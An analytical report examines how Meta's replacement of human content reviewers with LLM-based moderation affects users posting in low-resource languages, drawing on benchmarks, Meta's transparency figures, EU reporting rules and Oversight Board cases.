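| Language | Trained classifier | GPT-4o | Agreement between speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 89.5 | 83.3 | 0.55 |
| Igbo | 88.3 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
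| Zulu | 84.3 | 70.6 | 0.81 |
| Xhosa | 81.6 | 57.7 | 0.62 |
| Hausa | 78.1 | 59.4 | 0.75 |
| Tigrinya | 74.5 | 56.2 | 0.46 |
| Twi | 63.7 | 62.6 | 0.75 |
| Somali | 60.9 | 62.9 | 0.46 |
| Yoruba | 59.4 | 71.5 | 0.68 |

Across all 15 languages, the classifier averaged 74 and GPT-4o averaged 68, but GPT-4o scored higher in Somali, Yoruba and Algerian Arabic. The Yoruba data had only 150 hateful tweets, and on the hate label alone GPT-4o scored 53 while the classifier scored 12. So an LLM can do much better than a classifier when there are very few violating examples to learn from, as in most small languages.

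But where the researchers had enough labeled examples, a classifier far smaller than GPT-4o usually did better. In Hausa, the classifier scored 73 on the hate label and GPT-4o scored 41. If Meta replaced a good local classifier with a general LLM, moderation in that language could get worse. Meta requires a new system to outperform current methods first, which should prevent this if the requirement applies to each language separately.

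Adding 20 examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's average score from about 62 to 71. The gain was 23 points in Twi, which is spoken in southern Ghana, but only one point in Hausa. A few dozen well-labeled examples may be enough to improve moderation noticeably in some languages, but Meta can't know which ones without testing them.

The Hausa word "aboki" means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For reasons like this, many tweets the researchers found by searching for insults were harmless. They advise against using models trained on their data to remove posts automatically, and want native or near-native speakers to stay involved.

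AfriHate has no English tweets, so it can't be used to compare models' performance with their performance in English. AfriHate also collected tweets by searching for hateful keywords and, in some languages, by picking out likely violations by hand, which made hate speech much more common in the dataset than on a real platform. A score of 80 on AfriHate would probably correspond to much lower precision on a random day's posts.

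### How often native speakers agree

A model's score also depends on the people who labelled the test. If they disagree about which posts are hateful, even a model that understands the language perfectly can't match all of them. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 if people always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance.

For the 2022 tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found only moderate agreement, with an average kappa of 0.47 across the eight languages.

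| Language | Agreement between speakers (kappa) | Best classifier (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Turkish speakers agreed with one another the most, but the best classifier, Perspective API, did worst in Turkish. Human disagreement therefore can't explain the poor result. The more likely reason is that Perspective API did not officially support Turkish. It accepted Turkish text and returned scores, but the scores were nearly useless. This is a good reason to distrust any count of languages based only on what a system accepts.

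Agreement was not generally worse in African languages. AfriHate reports kappas from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Zulu and Kinyarwanda. It uses a different version of kappa, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those for Twitter. If it calculates kappa over its three labels, two speakers gave the same label to roughly 64% of Somali tweets and 87% of Zulu ones.

Annotators disagree mostly about borderline posts. All three annotators in HateDay gave the same label to 93% of tweets, but most tweets are obviously harmless. In one analysis from the 2026 study, all three had chosen the hate label for only 103 of the 423 hateful tweets. By contrast, kappa was 0.85 on SEAHateCheck's test sentences, which the researchers wrote to be unambiguous.

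Disagreement among annotators limits what a model's score can mean, but it doesn't set a strict maximum score. Most tests count the majority's label as correct, and a model can match the majority more often than any single annotator does. A single reviewer at a vendor would also disagree with the majority quite often. A fair test would therefore compare the model with a reviewer who speaks the language, judging both against the same panel.

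Comparisons between LLMs and human reviewers are hard to find for smaller languages. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) reports that an LLM came within about 3% of human reviewers' accuracy when labelling images and videos, measured against labels from policy specialists. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) found that people judged videos in several languages more accurately than versions of GPT, Gemini and Llama, especially in complicated cases, and that the models had trouble with some languages. The two studies used different material and policies, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Neither shows how an LLM would compare with a careful reviewer in Dagbani, or with a Kenyan reviewer who has 25 seconds to judge a Tanzanian post.

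### Whether newer models close the gap

Stronger models seem to narrow the gap between languages. In UbuntuGuard, a small Qwen model and the much larger DeepSeek-3.1 both scored 98 in English. When everything was translated into African languages, Qwen scored 72 and DeepSeek 81. In SEAHateCheck, o3's scores in its best and worst languages were nine points apart, compared with 20 for Pangea. Near-maximum scores in English can therefore hide both progress and failures in other languages.

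OpenAI, Google and others have released considerably stronger models since these tests. No one appears to have published AfriHate results for them, so the GPT-4o results may well understate how well current LLMs perform. On the 2022 tweets, which are a harder test, GPT-5.1 still had very low precision despite being much newer than GPT-4o, although it was given only a short definition and no examples. To act safely on its own, a newer model would have to wrongly flag only a tiny fraction of harmless posts.

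Meta's own systems could also do better than any public model, because Meta can train them on its reviewers' decisions and give them the account's history and the conversation around a post. Training on those decisions probably helps least in languages where Meta has had few reviewers.

### What the tests leave out

Outside tests mostly cover hate speech, while the results Meta published in March were about scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and stolen accounts, so one set of results can't do much to confirm or refute the other.

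LLMs may do well at detecting scams. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) found that LLMs performed better on unfamiliar scams than models trained specifically to detect scams. This could help in languages with no labelled examples of scams, if the model understands the text.

Research on scams in other languages has barely started. Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, released what they describe as the first public collection of Turkish scam calls with both audio and transcripts. It has only 100 conversations, some of them harmless. The seven LLMs they tested did better with transcripts than with audio, and correcting the transcripts by hand made little difference. Speech recognition mistakes may therefore harm scam detection less than one might expect, at least in Turkish, perhaps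 because a long phone call offers far more clues than a short video with a single slur.

Scams are also difficult to label from text alone. For the 2022 tweets, agreement between native speakers averaged a kappa of 0.25 for scams and 0.71 for adult content. A tweet offering cheap phones may be honest, and readers often can't tell from the words. Meta can check the account and the web address, so its systems may detect scams that a reader of the text would miss. Moderation of adult content would be easier to test in each language, since speakers mostly agree about what counts.

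Most safety tests also lack mixed-language text, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Ng and colleagues note that people in Southeast Asia often mix languages to evade moderation, but they chose mostly single-language sentences to keep their comparisons clean and left mixed ones for future work.

Adding local knowledge to the prompt might fix these problems, but few studies have tested this on content about minorities in languages other than English. *Mod-Guide* (2026) describes a system that searches material supplied by Indigenous and religious minority communities and adds relevant passages to an LLM's prompt. Such a system could supply a note on a slur like "grain birds".

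## What has Meta disclosed about results by language, and who can check it?

Meta publishes overall accuracy figures for its moderation but does not appear to split them by language, except for the European Union's 24 official languages, as the law there requires. It does not appear to have published an error rate or the number of reviewers for a language such as Tigrinya, which is spoken in Ethiopia and Eritrea. Approved researchers can look for harmful Tigrinya posts that Meta left up, but they have almost no way to check posts it took down.

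### Precision worldwide

At the end of the first half of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so roughly one Facebook removal in 11 was a mistake. Meta first published global precision for the third quarter of 2025, when it was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. For December 2024, Meta gave a looser estimate of one or two mistakes in every ten removals, which implies precision of 80% to 90%.

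Precision has risen, especially on Instagram, but LLMs are only one possible reason. The higher thresholds Meta set in 2025 would probably have raised precision even without LLMs. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*, a Danish publication, cites an analysis by the group Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta cut the volume of its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025.

When Meta introduced the global figure, it didn't explain who decides whether a removal was correct. In Dagbani, the result could depend on who checks. If Meta rightly removed the post about "grain birds", a checker who read only an English translation would see a remark about birds and record a mistake.

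Meta also expresses its mistakes as a share of everything people post, which makes them look small. In the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. In the following quarter a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for what Meta called "a very brief period". Meta did not say how long that period was or which languages were affected. It now publishes these reports twice a year instead of four times, so outsiders may learn of similar problems later.

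### Prevalence

Precision covers only the content Meta removed. Prevalence is the figure that should reflect what Meta missed. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explains that the company estimates prevalence by labelling samples of content for violations.

Meta credits LLMs with one change in prevalence so far. On Facebook, views of adult nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% of all views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events. Prevalence changed little under most other rules.

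The fall of nearly 30% in nudity is a good result, but it is weak evidence about performance across languages, since a model can recognize most nudity without reading anything. It is also unclear how much of the fall is real. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity had risen from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, which Meta attributed to better training and workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. A change in labelling can therefore move the figure by as much as the improvement Meta credits to LLMs. Labelling may well have changed again, because Meta announced in March 2026 that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, and the fall in nudity appeared in the next report. Meta may be right about the cause, but its summary of the results doesn't separate the effects of better enforcement and new labelling.

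### 13% fewer mistakes, 10% more violations

In Meta's internal tests, LLMs made on average 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations, according to heise online. Both figures are relative, so the absolute improvement depends on how well the reviewers did. If reviewers were wrong about 10 removals in every 100, the models would be wrong about 8.7. If reviewers found 50 of every 100 violations, the models would find 55.

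Meta does not appear to have published those starting points, or which rules and languages it tested. The comparison also depends on who the human reviewers were, since a rushed reviewer at a vendor is easier to outperform than an expert with ten minutes per post. Some Meta employees have complained that the company lacks adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta denies.

### What an average can hide

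A global figure is almost unaffected by what happens in a small language. Suppose Tigrinya accounts for 0.5% of Facebook's removals, and half of those are wrong. If precision in every other language is 91.2%, the global figure is

(0.995 × 91.2%) + (0.005 × 50%) = 91.0%.

If Meta then brought Tigrinya up to 91.2% as well, global precision would rise by 0.2 points, too little to notice in a figure that Meta gives as "around 91%". If twenty languages had Tigrinya's original precision and share of removals, they would make up 10% of removals, and precision in the other languages would have to be about 95.6% to keep the global figure at 91%. Nobody could tell from the published figure whether this was the case or whether precision was 91% in every language.

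Precision also doesn't measure how much hate speech Meta fails to remove. If Meta removed nothing in Tigrinya, the language would have no effect on the figure, however much hate speech stayed up.

Prevalence counts those posts, but only in proportion to their views. Suppose one view in 1,000 is of a Tigrinya post, and the share of those views that break a given rule rises from 0.1% to 1%. That would be a tenfold increase for Tigrinya readers, but global prevalence would rise by only 0.0009 percentage points, and Meta reports prevalence in ranges that are usually 0.01 points wide. Meta's own staff might not notice either, because a random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 100 views of Tigrinya posts, and about one of those would be a violation. To measure the language separately, Meta would have to deliberately sample many more Tigrinya posts.

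### When AI does the measuring

Using AI to measure prevalence can also hide enforcement mistakes. If a model misses a kind of post during enforcement, the same model, or one trained on similar text, will probably miss it again in the sample, leaving it out of the statistics.

In an invented sample of 100,000 views of Dagbani posts, 1,000 are views of hateful posts. Of these, 600 involve a plain insult, such as a comparison with rats, and 400 involve the slur "grain birds". Suppose Meta deploys a model that removes the plain insults before anyone reads them but leaves the slurs up. Prevalence falls from 1% to about 0.4%, and a Dagbani speaker who labels a new sample will find roughly that. If the model labels the sample instead, it will find nothing, and Meta will record a prevalence of zero while the slurs are still being viewed.

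AI could still be useful here because people label slowly, and where Meta has nobody who reads a language well, its human labels may be poor too. A model could label enough posts to estimate prevalence separately for many languages, which Meta has not done in its public reports. But Meta would need speakers of each language to check part of the sample, including posts the model did not flag. Meta does not appear to have explained how it checks its AI measurements, or whether it checks them by language.

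### What EU law requires

In the EU, Meta has to publish much more. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to report how many moderators they have for each official language and how accurate their automated systems are in each. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) describes newer, more specific rules that require platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for content their software removed, and to explain how they calculated these figures.

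The first reports in this format covered the second half of 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave results for all 24 official languages. X gave them for seven, while TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube split them by country. By this standard, Meta is more open than its competitors.

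The table shows some of the overall results, which the companies calculated themselves.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| TikTok | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, ads | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.9996 |

Facebook's software could have near-perfect accuracy and still miss 48% of violations because nearly all posts are harmless. If 1,000 of a million posts were violations, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would remove 520 of them and about 22 harmless posts. It would be wrong about roughly 500 posts, so its accuracy would round to 1.00.

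A recall of 0.52 is the most useful number Meta has published about what its software misses, and it comes from a region whose main languages have far more training data than Tigrinya. The figure predates the March 2026 announcement and counts only what software removed, so reviewers may have caught some of the violations it missed. Recall is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how each company looks for missed violations. YouTube's recall of almost zero for users' content and almost 1 for ads probably reflects its method more than its software.

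Facebook's precision of 96% in these reports is also higher than the global figure of just over 90% for the third quarter of 2025. For Instagram, the figures are 97% and just over 87%. The EU figures cover automated removals, while the global ones cover all removals, and Meta may also count mistakes differently in the two. Anyone who quotes Meta's precision therefore needs to say whether they mean the EU or the global figure.

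### German, Latvian and Maltese

For the first half of 2025, Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) measured accuracy more crudely, by the share of automated removals that Meta later reversed. The table shows this share for eight languages, along with the number of reviewers for Facebook and Instagram combined and the number of Facebook users in the countries where each language is mainly spoken.

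| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automated removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 | 16.2% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 million | | 6.4% |
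| Maltese | 1 | under 1 million | | 24.7% |
| Irish | 0 | | | 6.3% |

The reviewer numbers are the clearest evidence in Meta's reports of how unevenly it staffs languages. Latvian had fewer reviewers per Facebook user than Burmese did in late 2018, though many people in Latvia post in Russian, which this table leaves out. Maltese had only one reviewer, so presumably nobody covered the language when that person was away. Irish had no reviewers, even though it is an official EU language, but this matters less because nearly all Irish speakers also use English.

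The reversal rates are harder to interpret, and Meta calls them only "directionally approximate". The rate for German was about three times the rate for Estonian, but it is difficult to believe that the software was three times as reliable in Estonian. Meta reverses a removal only if something prompts it to look again, usually an appeal, and people may appeal less often in some languages. The rate also depends on which rules the software was enforcing. Meta restored content after about 55% of complaints over nudity removals and 12% of those over hateful conduct, so a language with many nudity removals will tend to have a high reversal rate. In Estonian, the software may also have attempted only the easy cases, such as spam and copies of banned images.

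Meta's overall reversal rate for the same period was 4.1%, lower than the rate in any of the 24 languages. The lowest of those was 5.9%, for Slovenian. An average can't normally be lower than everything it averages, so the overall figure must include a great deal that the language figures leave out. It covers Instagram as well as Facebook, and probably accounts and other items with no language. Meta reversed its removals of Italian posts much more often than 4.1% of the time.

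The same report shows that software made 94% of Meta's nudity removals in the EU, but only 49% of its removals for hateful conduct and 11% of those for violence and incitement. The last two rules are among those that depend most on language, so their shares should rise in later reports if LLMs are taking over this work.

The reviewer counts in the 2025 report add up to 7,932. About two-thirds are for Spanish and Portuguese, whose teams also help cover the rest of the world. Social Media Today reports that Meta's count of EU moderators was about 7,700 in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its report on the first half of that year, a cut of nearly a quarter. A cut that size could come entirely from Spanish or could include two of the three Latvian reviewers. People can track such changes by language in Meta's EU reports, but not for Tigrinya.

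### Checks on the EU reports

The EU also has several ways to test what Meta reports, though none of them checks a sample of removed posts in each language. Platforms have to send a record of each moderation decision to a public database, and Facebook's totals there roughly match its own reports. But the records leave out the posts. They are also inconsistent with Meta's reports of a great deal of automated moderation, because Meta marks none of its decisions in the database as fully automated.

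Outside auditors check whether each company complies with the DSA, and the companies publish assessments of the risks their services create. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) says these documents don't address whether the companies are keeping users safe. They measure companies against the risks the law lists, so Meta could do well in an audit even if no one had tested its software in Maltese.

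People in the EU can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which covers Facebook and Instagram. Its disputes involve both removed posts and potentially harmful ones that a platform left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In the first half of 2025, these bodies sent Meta 491 decisions on Facebook disputes. They reversed Meta in 295 (60%), and Meta carried out 32% of the decisions. People bring only cases they think Meta got wrong, so the 60% isn't an error rate.

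A Tigrinya speaker could in principle use such a body from Stockholm but not from Ethiopia. Even for posts within the EU, the language tables omit Tigrinya because it isn't an official language there. The only information Meta gives about such languages is that it has "additional language-based content reviewers" for them.

### Türkiye, India and everywhere else

Outside the EU, how much Meta publishes about a country depends largely on that country's laws. Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* lists reports for Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Texas and others, but none for any African country.

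Turkish law gives Meta 48 hours to answer requests to remove content that violates someone's privacy or personal rights. Meta reports on these requests twice a year, in English and Turkish. According to Meta, the reports cover how many requests it received from courts and authorities, what it did about them, and the staff who moderate content in Türkiye, including their language skills. The reports help track government pressure and, to some extent, staffing, but a count of requests can't show how often Meta misjudges posts in Turkish, let alone Kurdish.

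India requires monthly reports from Meta, which also gives some Indian figures in its announcements. Free Press Journal's *Meta Unveils New AI Tools To Combat Child Sexual Exploitation Online* reports that Meta acted on 5.3 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content in India in the first half of 2026, out of 33.2 million worldwide. Software found over 98% of the Indian content before anyone reported it. That figure is very little evidence of how well Meta's systems read any particular Indian language, because much of the material is presumably images and video, and people in India post in dozens of languages.

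### The Oversight Board's recommendations

The Oversight Board has asked Meta for some of the missing information, but its recommendations are not binding. Meta had responded to 326 of them by the end of 2025. For 80% of those, it had committed either to carry them out or, much more weakly, to explore whether it could. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to checking results by language, with their status at the end of 2025.

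| Subject of the case | What the board asked for | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-check, a program of extra review before Meta removes some users' posts | Rates of wrongful removals and of violations left up, and time to a decision by country and language | Accepted in part, still checking the data |
| Medicine donations for Sri Lanka | The number of exceptions Meta makes when a rule's wording defeats its purpose, by region or language | Accepted in part, still considering how to publish |
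| Donald Trump's suspension | Restrictions on accounts, by region and country | Accepted in part, closed as complete |
| "From the river to the sea", on research access | Access to Meta's research tool within three weeks for people who had used its predecessor | Accepted in part, closed as complete |
| The same case | A survey showing that 75% of researchers find the new tool adequate | Accepted in part, closed as complete |

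The cross-check recommendation comes closest to giving outsiders the data they would need. Meta reported that its systems can now produce many of the figures, and that it would decide how to share them after checking the data in 2026. But only the time to a decision would be broken down by language, and the figures might contain little or nothing about ordinary Tigrinya posts, because cross-check covers posts that Meta singles out for extra protection from mistaken removal.

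The board had asked Meta for figures on account restrictions by region and country. Meta considered the matter complete because its EU reports include such data for EU member states, but those figures don't cover users elsewhere, such as in Ethiopia.

The board can also learn about Meta's moderation in a language by taking up a single case. If it chose a Tigrinya post, it could ask Meta how its software had scored the post and whether anyone who read it knew Tigrinya. The answers might reveal a serious gap, but one post can't show how common it is. A commissioned review, like the one BSR did of Arabic and Hebrew, can cover a whole language, but Meta decides whether to pay for one and how much of it to publish.

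### Researcher access

The Meta Content Library is the main way for outsiders to study posts in bulk. Approved researchers can use it to search public posts on Meta's platforms, excluding ads. It replaced CrowdTangle, which journalists had also relied on. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, writes that Meta continued to expand access in the second half of 2025. According to Meta's public list of changes, the company has added comments, as well as posts in groups and events.

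Whether researchers have enough access is in dispute. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta was breaching its duty to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025). The Commission also objected to how Meta lets users report illegal content and challenge decisions. It settled those two complaints on 30 November 2026 by making Meta's commitments legally binding, according to its notice *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, which does not mention researcher access. Meta closed the Oversight Board's recommendation for a survey without reporting a result.

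A team with access could study fairly well what Meta leaves up in Tigrinya. They would search for common Tigrinya words, separate the results from Amharic, which uses the same script, and have several native speakers label a random sample under Meta's published rules. If 0.5% of Tigrinya posts broke the hate speech rule, compared with 0.1% of English posts, that would be strong evidence of a gap. The team would need to label tens of thousands of posts and would miss private groups and messages.

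Researchers could not study wrongful removals the same way, because a post that Meta has taken down is presumably no longer in the library. They might track which posts disappear over several weeks, if Meta's terms allow it, but people also delete their own posts, and software may remove a post before any researcher could find it. Estimating precision in Tigrinya requires someone to read removed posts, which Meta controls. Meta could give a few hundred of them, with names removed, to independent Tigrinya speakers.

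## What changes for people who post in these languages as human review is cut?

The cuts will probably do the most damage in languages where Meta had only a few reviewers. A large team can lose most of its members and still decide appeals and check the software, but a team of six might disappear. In languages that never had reviewers, an LLM is an improvement even if it catches only the most obvious threats, but it will also remove harmless posts, and there may be nobody at Meta who can recognize these mistakes.

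### How quickly Meta is replacing reviewers

The *Financial Times* reported that by June 2026 LLMs had taken over about half of the review requests that once went to people, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) repeats these figures. The Decoder, summarizing the same report, writes that Meta had already replaced that half in 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement in March 2026 that it was only beginning to deploy the new systems. Social Media Today's summary (2026) applies the 90% target to virtually all decisions about posts and ads, but Wallace and heise online limit it to certain types of content.

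If AI handled 50% of requests for a type of content in June, reaching 90% by December would leave human reviewers with 10 of every 100 requests instead of 50. That would cut their share by four-fifths in six months, although Meta had spoken in March of a change "over the next few years". Meta does not appear to have said whether it is on track, or in which languages human reviewers will do the remaining work.

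According to heise online, people who spoke to the newspaper said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its huge investments in AI, and that the change would save billions of dollars. Meta denies this and says the reason is quality. Cost-cutting could still remove reviewers of small languages, even though dismissing six Somali reviewers saves very little compared with dismissing a thousand Spanish ones. Meta buys much of its review from vendors, and when it ends a contract, everyone at a site may lose their job at once, including the only people there who read a particular language.

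### Contracts and sites

The largest documented loss of moderators happened before the March announcement. The Canadian company Telus International laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025, citing the end of its contract with Meta, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). In September 2026 a union, FIST, asked a court to cancel the layoffs, which it called retaliation. More than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination based on language and origin. The timing makes it hard to attribute these layoffs to the new AI systems.

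More cuts followed in 2026. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026), an Australian university newsletter, reports that Meta's cuts threatened more than a thousand jobs in Dublin, including 720 at a contractor that does both content moderation and AI training. Moderators in Singapore were also affected. APC points out that Meta shed about 8,000 of its own employees, including some from the integrity teams that work on abuse of its platforms. These layoffs are in tension with Meta's promise to strengthen its internal workforce as it relied less on vendors.

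In February 2026 Meta also abruptly ended a contract in Kenya, leaving more than 1,000 people without work. They were data annotators, who label examples to train AI, not moderators. The job losses could still affect moderation if some of the annotators had been labelling posts in Swahili or other African languages, but RMIT does not describe what they labelled.

These cases don't show what has happened to the moderation sites that serve Africa, South Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. heise online reports that the first job losses will be at vendors whose contracts Meta doesn't renew, but it doesn't name countries, and Meta does not appear to have published a list. Some sites in these regions may well have closed. A closure in Europe can also affect people elsewhere, because the Spanish and Portuguese teams listed in Meta's EU reports help cover the rest of the world.

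### A language with no reviewers

Suppose Meta has never had a reviewer who reads Dagbani. Before the change, its software could remove nudity and copies of banned images from Dagbani posts, but a written threat would probably stay up. If readers reported it, the report would either go unreviewed or go to someone who could only guess what the post said.

An LLM that reads some Dagbani can find the threat before anyone reports it. It can also review every report within seconds, even at night after a riot, when there would be no time to recruit people. If it explains its decision in Dagbani, the author learns which rule he broke. Meta's expansion has the most to offer in this situation because nobody loses a human reviewer in exchange.

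The drawback is over-enforcement. Hateful posts are so rare that even a fairly accurate model can remove more harmless posts than hateful ones, where previously Meta might have removed hardly any of either. The change helps people targeted by the hateful posts but hurts people whose harmless posts are removed.

The model can miss a new slur that comes out of local events, such as "grain birds", just as Meta did before the change, and without new labels it may keep making the same mistakes. If a farmer appeals the removal of a post about actual birds and the same model rejects the appeal, Meta records two matching decisions and has no sign that the removal was wrong.

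One part-time reader of Dagbani could help a great deal by checking a few hundred removals a month and writing notes on new slurs for the model's prompt. Meta could then assess how well the model works in Dagbani, for a tiny fraction of what it saves on larger teams.

### A language with a few reviewers

Somali had at least six reviewers in early 2025, but a case from that January shows that human review did not always protect people well. The Oversight Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) concerns a Facebook page with about 90,000 followers that covered news in Somaliland, a self-declared republic where the authorities put heavy pressure on journalists. The page published four posts in Somali about the president's trips abroad, an official ceremony and a political conference.

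Two users reported the page. One reviewer took it down as Hateful Conduct and also removed the four posts, which nobody had reported and which attacked no one. The owner appealed, and six people, including the reviewer who had made the original decisions, carried out eight reviews of the posts. The removals stood. A separate appeal over the page never got enough priority to reach a reviewer, and Meta's system closed it automatically.

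Meta restored everything after the board selected the case, but could not explain the original decisions. It blamed the errors made on appeal on reviewers' "lack of concentration due to fatigue" and on a fault in their software, which automatically completed any task a moderator left open while away. The board found ten more wrongful removals from Somaliland.

An LLM would not have been tired, and one with decent Somali would probably have recognized that a caption about a president's trip isn't an attack on a protected group. It could have warned the first reviewer or sent the case to someone else. So the most promising arrangement in a language like Somali is for a model to work alongside the existing reviewers, with each catching some of the other's mistakes. The model would find posts that nobody had reported, and the reviewers would recognize the name of a new militia or an insult for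 a particular clan.

But Meta plans to use fewer people as the models improve. The table shows the effect of cutting every team by the same proportion, assuming each remaining reviewer makes 700 decisions a day, 250 days a year. The team sizes are illustrative, except for the six.

| Reviewers before | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | Human decisions a year after a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
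| 6 | 3 | 0 or 1 | 0 to 175,000 |
| 200 | 100 | 20 | 3.5 million |

Cutting a team of six reviewers can weaken safeguards as well as slow reviews. Meta's Dynamic Multi Review sends a case to additional reviewers until enough of them agree. In the Somaliland case, Meta turned it on for the appeals over posts but not for the page. Meta says the choice depends partly on how many reviewers are available. The safeguard can't work with only one reviewer. The board also recommended that Meta stop reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions. Under that rule, if the only Somali reviewer removed a post, no reviewer who reads Somali could judge the appeal.

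The remaining reviewer would also have to check the model's decisions. If the model removes 300 Somali posts a day, one person could read a sample of them but would have little time left for reports about posts it left up. When that person takes a holiday or resigns, nobody is left to label new posts. Meta might keep small teams intact for these reasons, but it has not promised to. Doing so would be sensible and cheap.

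Some existing labels aren't worth keeping, either. If Meta trained a model on the decisions the Somali reviewers made while tired, the model would learn to classify ordinary political reporting as hateful. Meta has reportedly trained models on appeal decisions, and the appeal decisions in this case were also wrong.

### A language with a full team

People who post in Spanish or Portuguese have less to fear from the loss of reviewers. Twenty people making 3.5 million decisions a year can supply new labels, test the model on each rule and still handle the hardest appeals. The model detects violations quickly, makes more consistent decisions and can take over reviewing most of the graphic videos. If a slang word changes meaning during an election, somebody on the team will probably know within a day.

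Moderation mistakes in these languages can still affect many people because there are so many posts. If 100 million people have accounts in a language, a fault that wrongly restricts one account in 10,000 affects 10,000 accounts. A smaller review team may take longer to restore them.

Even a well-staffed language team can also lose coverage of a dialect or regional language. Twenty remaining Arabic reviewers might include nobody who knows Yemeni Arabic, and a Spanish team in Peru might lose its only member who reads Quechua, leaving nobody on the team who could read posts in that language. Meta could avoid this by considering dialect and region as well as language when it decides which reviewers to keep, but it would have little reason to if it looked only at average accuracy for Arabic or Spanish.

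### Who reads an appeal?

Anyone can still appeal after Meta acts on a post or account, but Meta commits to having a person decide only in high-risk cases, such as disabled accounts. The farmer whose remark about birds was removed is appealing over a single post, so his appeal may never reach a human reviewer.

An appeal is a weak check if the same model reviews the post again. LLMs' outputs can vary, so the model might give a different answer, but that can happen by chance without fixing what caused the mistake. A different model would be a better check if it can interpret Dagbani words that the first one can't.

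New information would help more. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026) recommended that platforms let people give written reasons for an appeal and prioritize human review in borderline cases. The farmer could then explain, in English if he speaks it, that birds are eating his millet. Both a model and a reviewer who reads no Dagbani could use this explanation. But someone who had used "grain birds" as a slur could tell the same story, and detecting the lie would take either a person who knows the district or evidence from the account's other posts.

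Human decisions on disabled accounts have the same weakness, because Meta hasn't said that the reviewer must read the account's language. Someone in another country could make the final decision after reading ten Dagbani posts only in an English translation that missed their slurs or jokes.

Many users doubt that people read these appeals. The board received more than 750 usable public comments on the June case, its first about a disabled account. Many commenters complained that the decisions to disable an account and to reject an appeal both seemed automatic, and others had found no way to appeal. Most people who comment on such a case have a grievance, and they can't see who or what read their appeal, so the comments don't show how often appeals are decided without human review. The board still found the comments consistent with complaints its members have received since 2020, and asked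 platforms to tell users what part automation played.

In the same case, two posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, and Meta did not review either promptly. The journalist got them removed by complaining to Meta employees she knew. SMEX, a digital rights group that works in West Asia and North Africa, argues that a reporting system has failed if it depends on such contacts. The group received 106 cases of content targeting women in the first half of 2026, and says platforms have become slower to respond to reports of online violence. It wants Meta to invest in both more human moderators and more accurate automation.

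Even before the cuts, human reviewers often did not read people's reports and appeals. During the conflict in Sudan, users reported a video of a captive held by the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Global Freedom of Expression (2024) recounts that Meta did not prioritize the reports for human review and closed an appeal without reading it. In an earlier case, the Oversight Board learned that a wrongly removed Urdu post had waited in a review queue without reaching a reviewer. Meta attributed this partly to the number of Urdu-speaking reviewers. Review by a model alone is an improvement for people whose appeals would otherwise be closed automatically.

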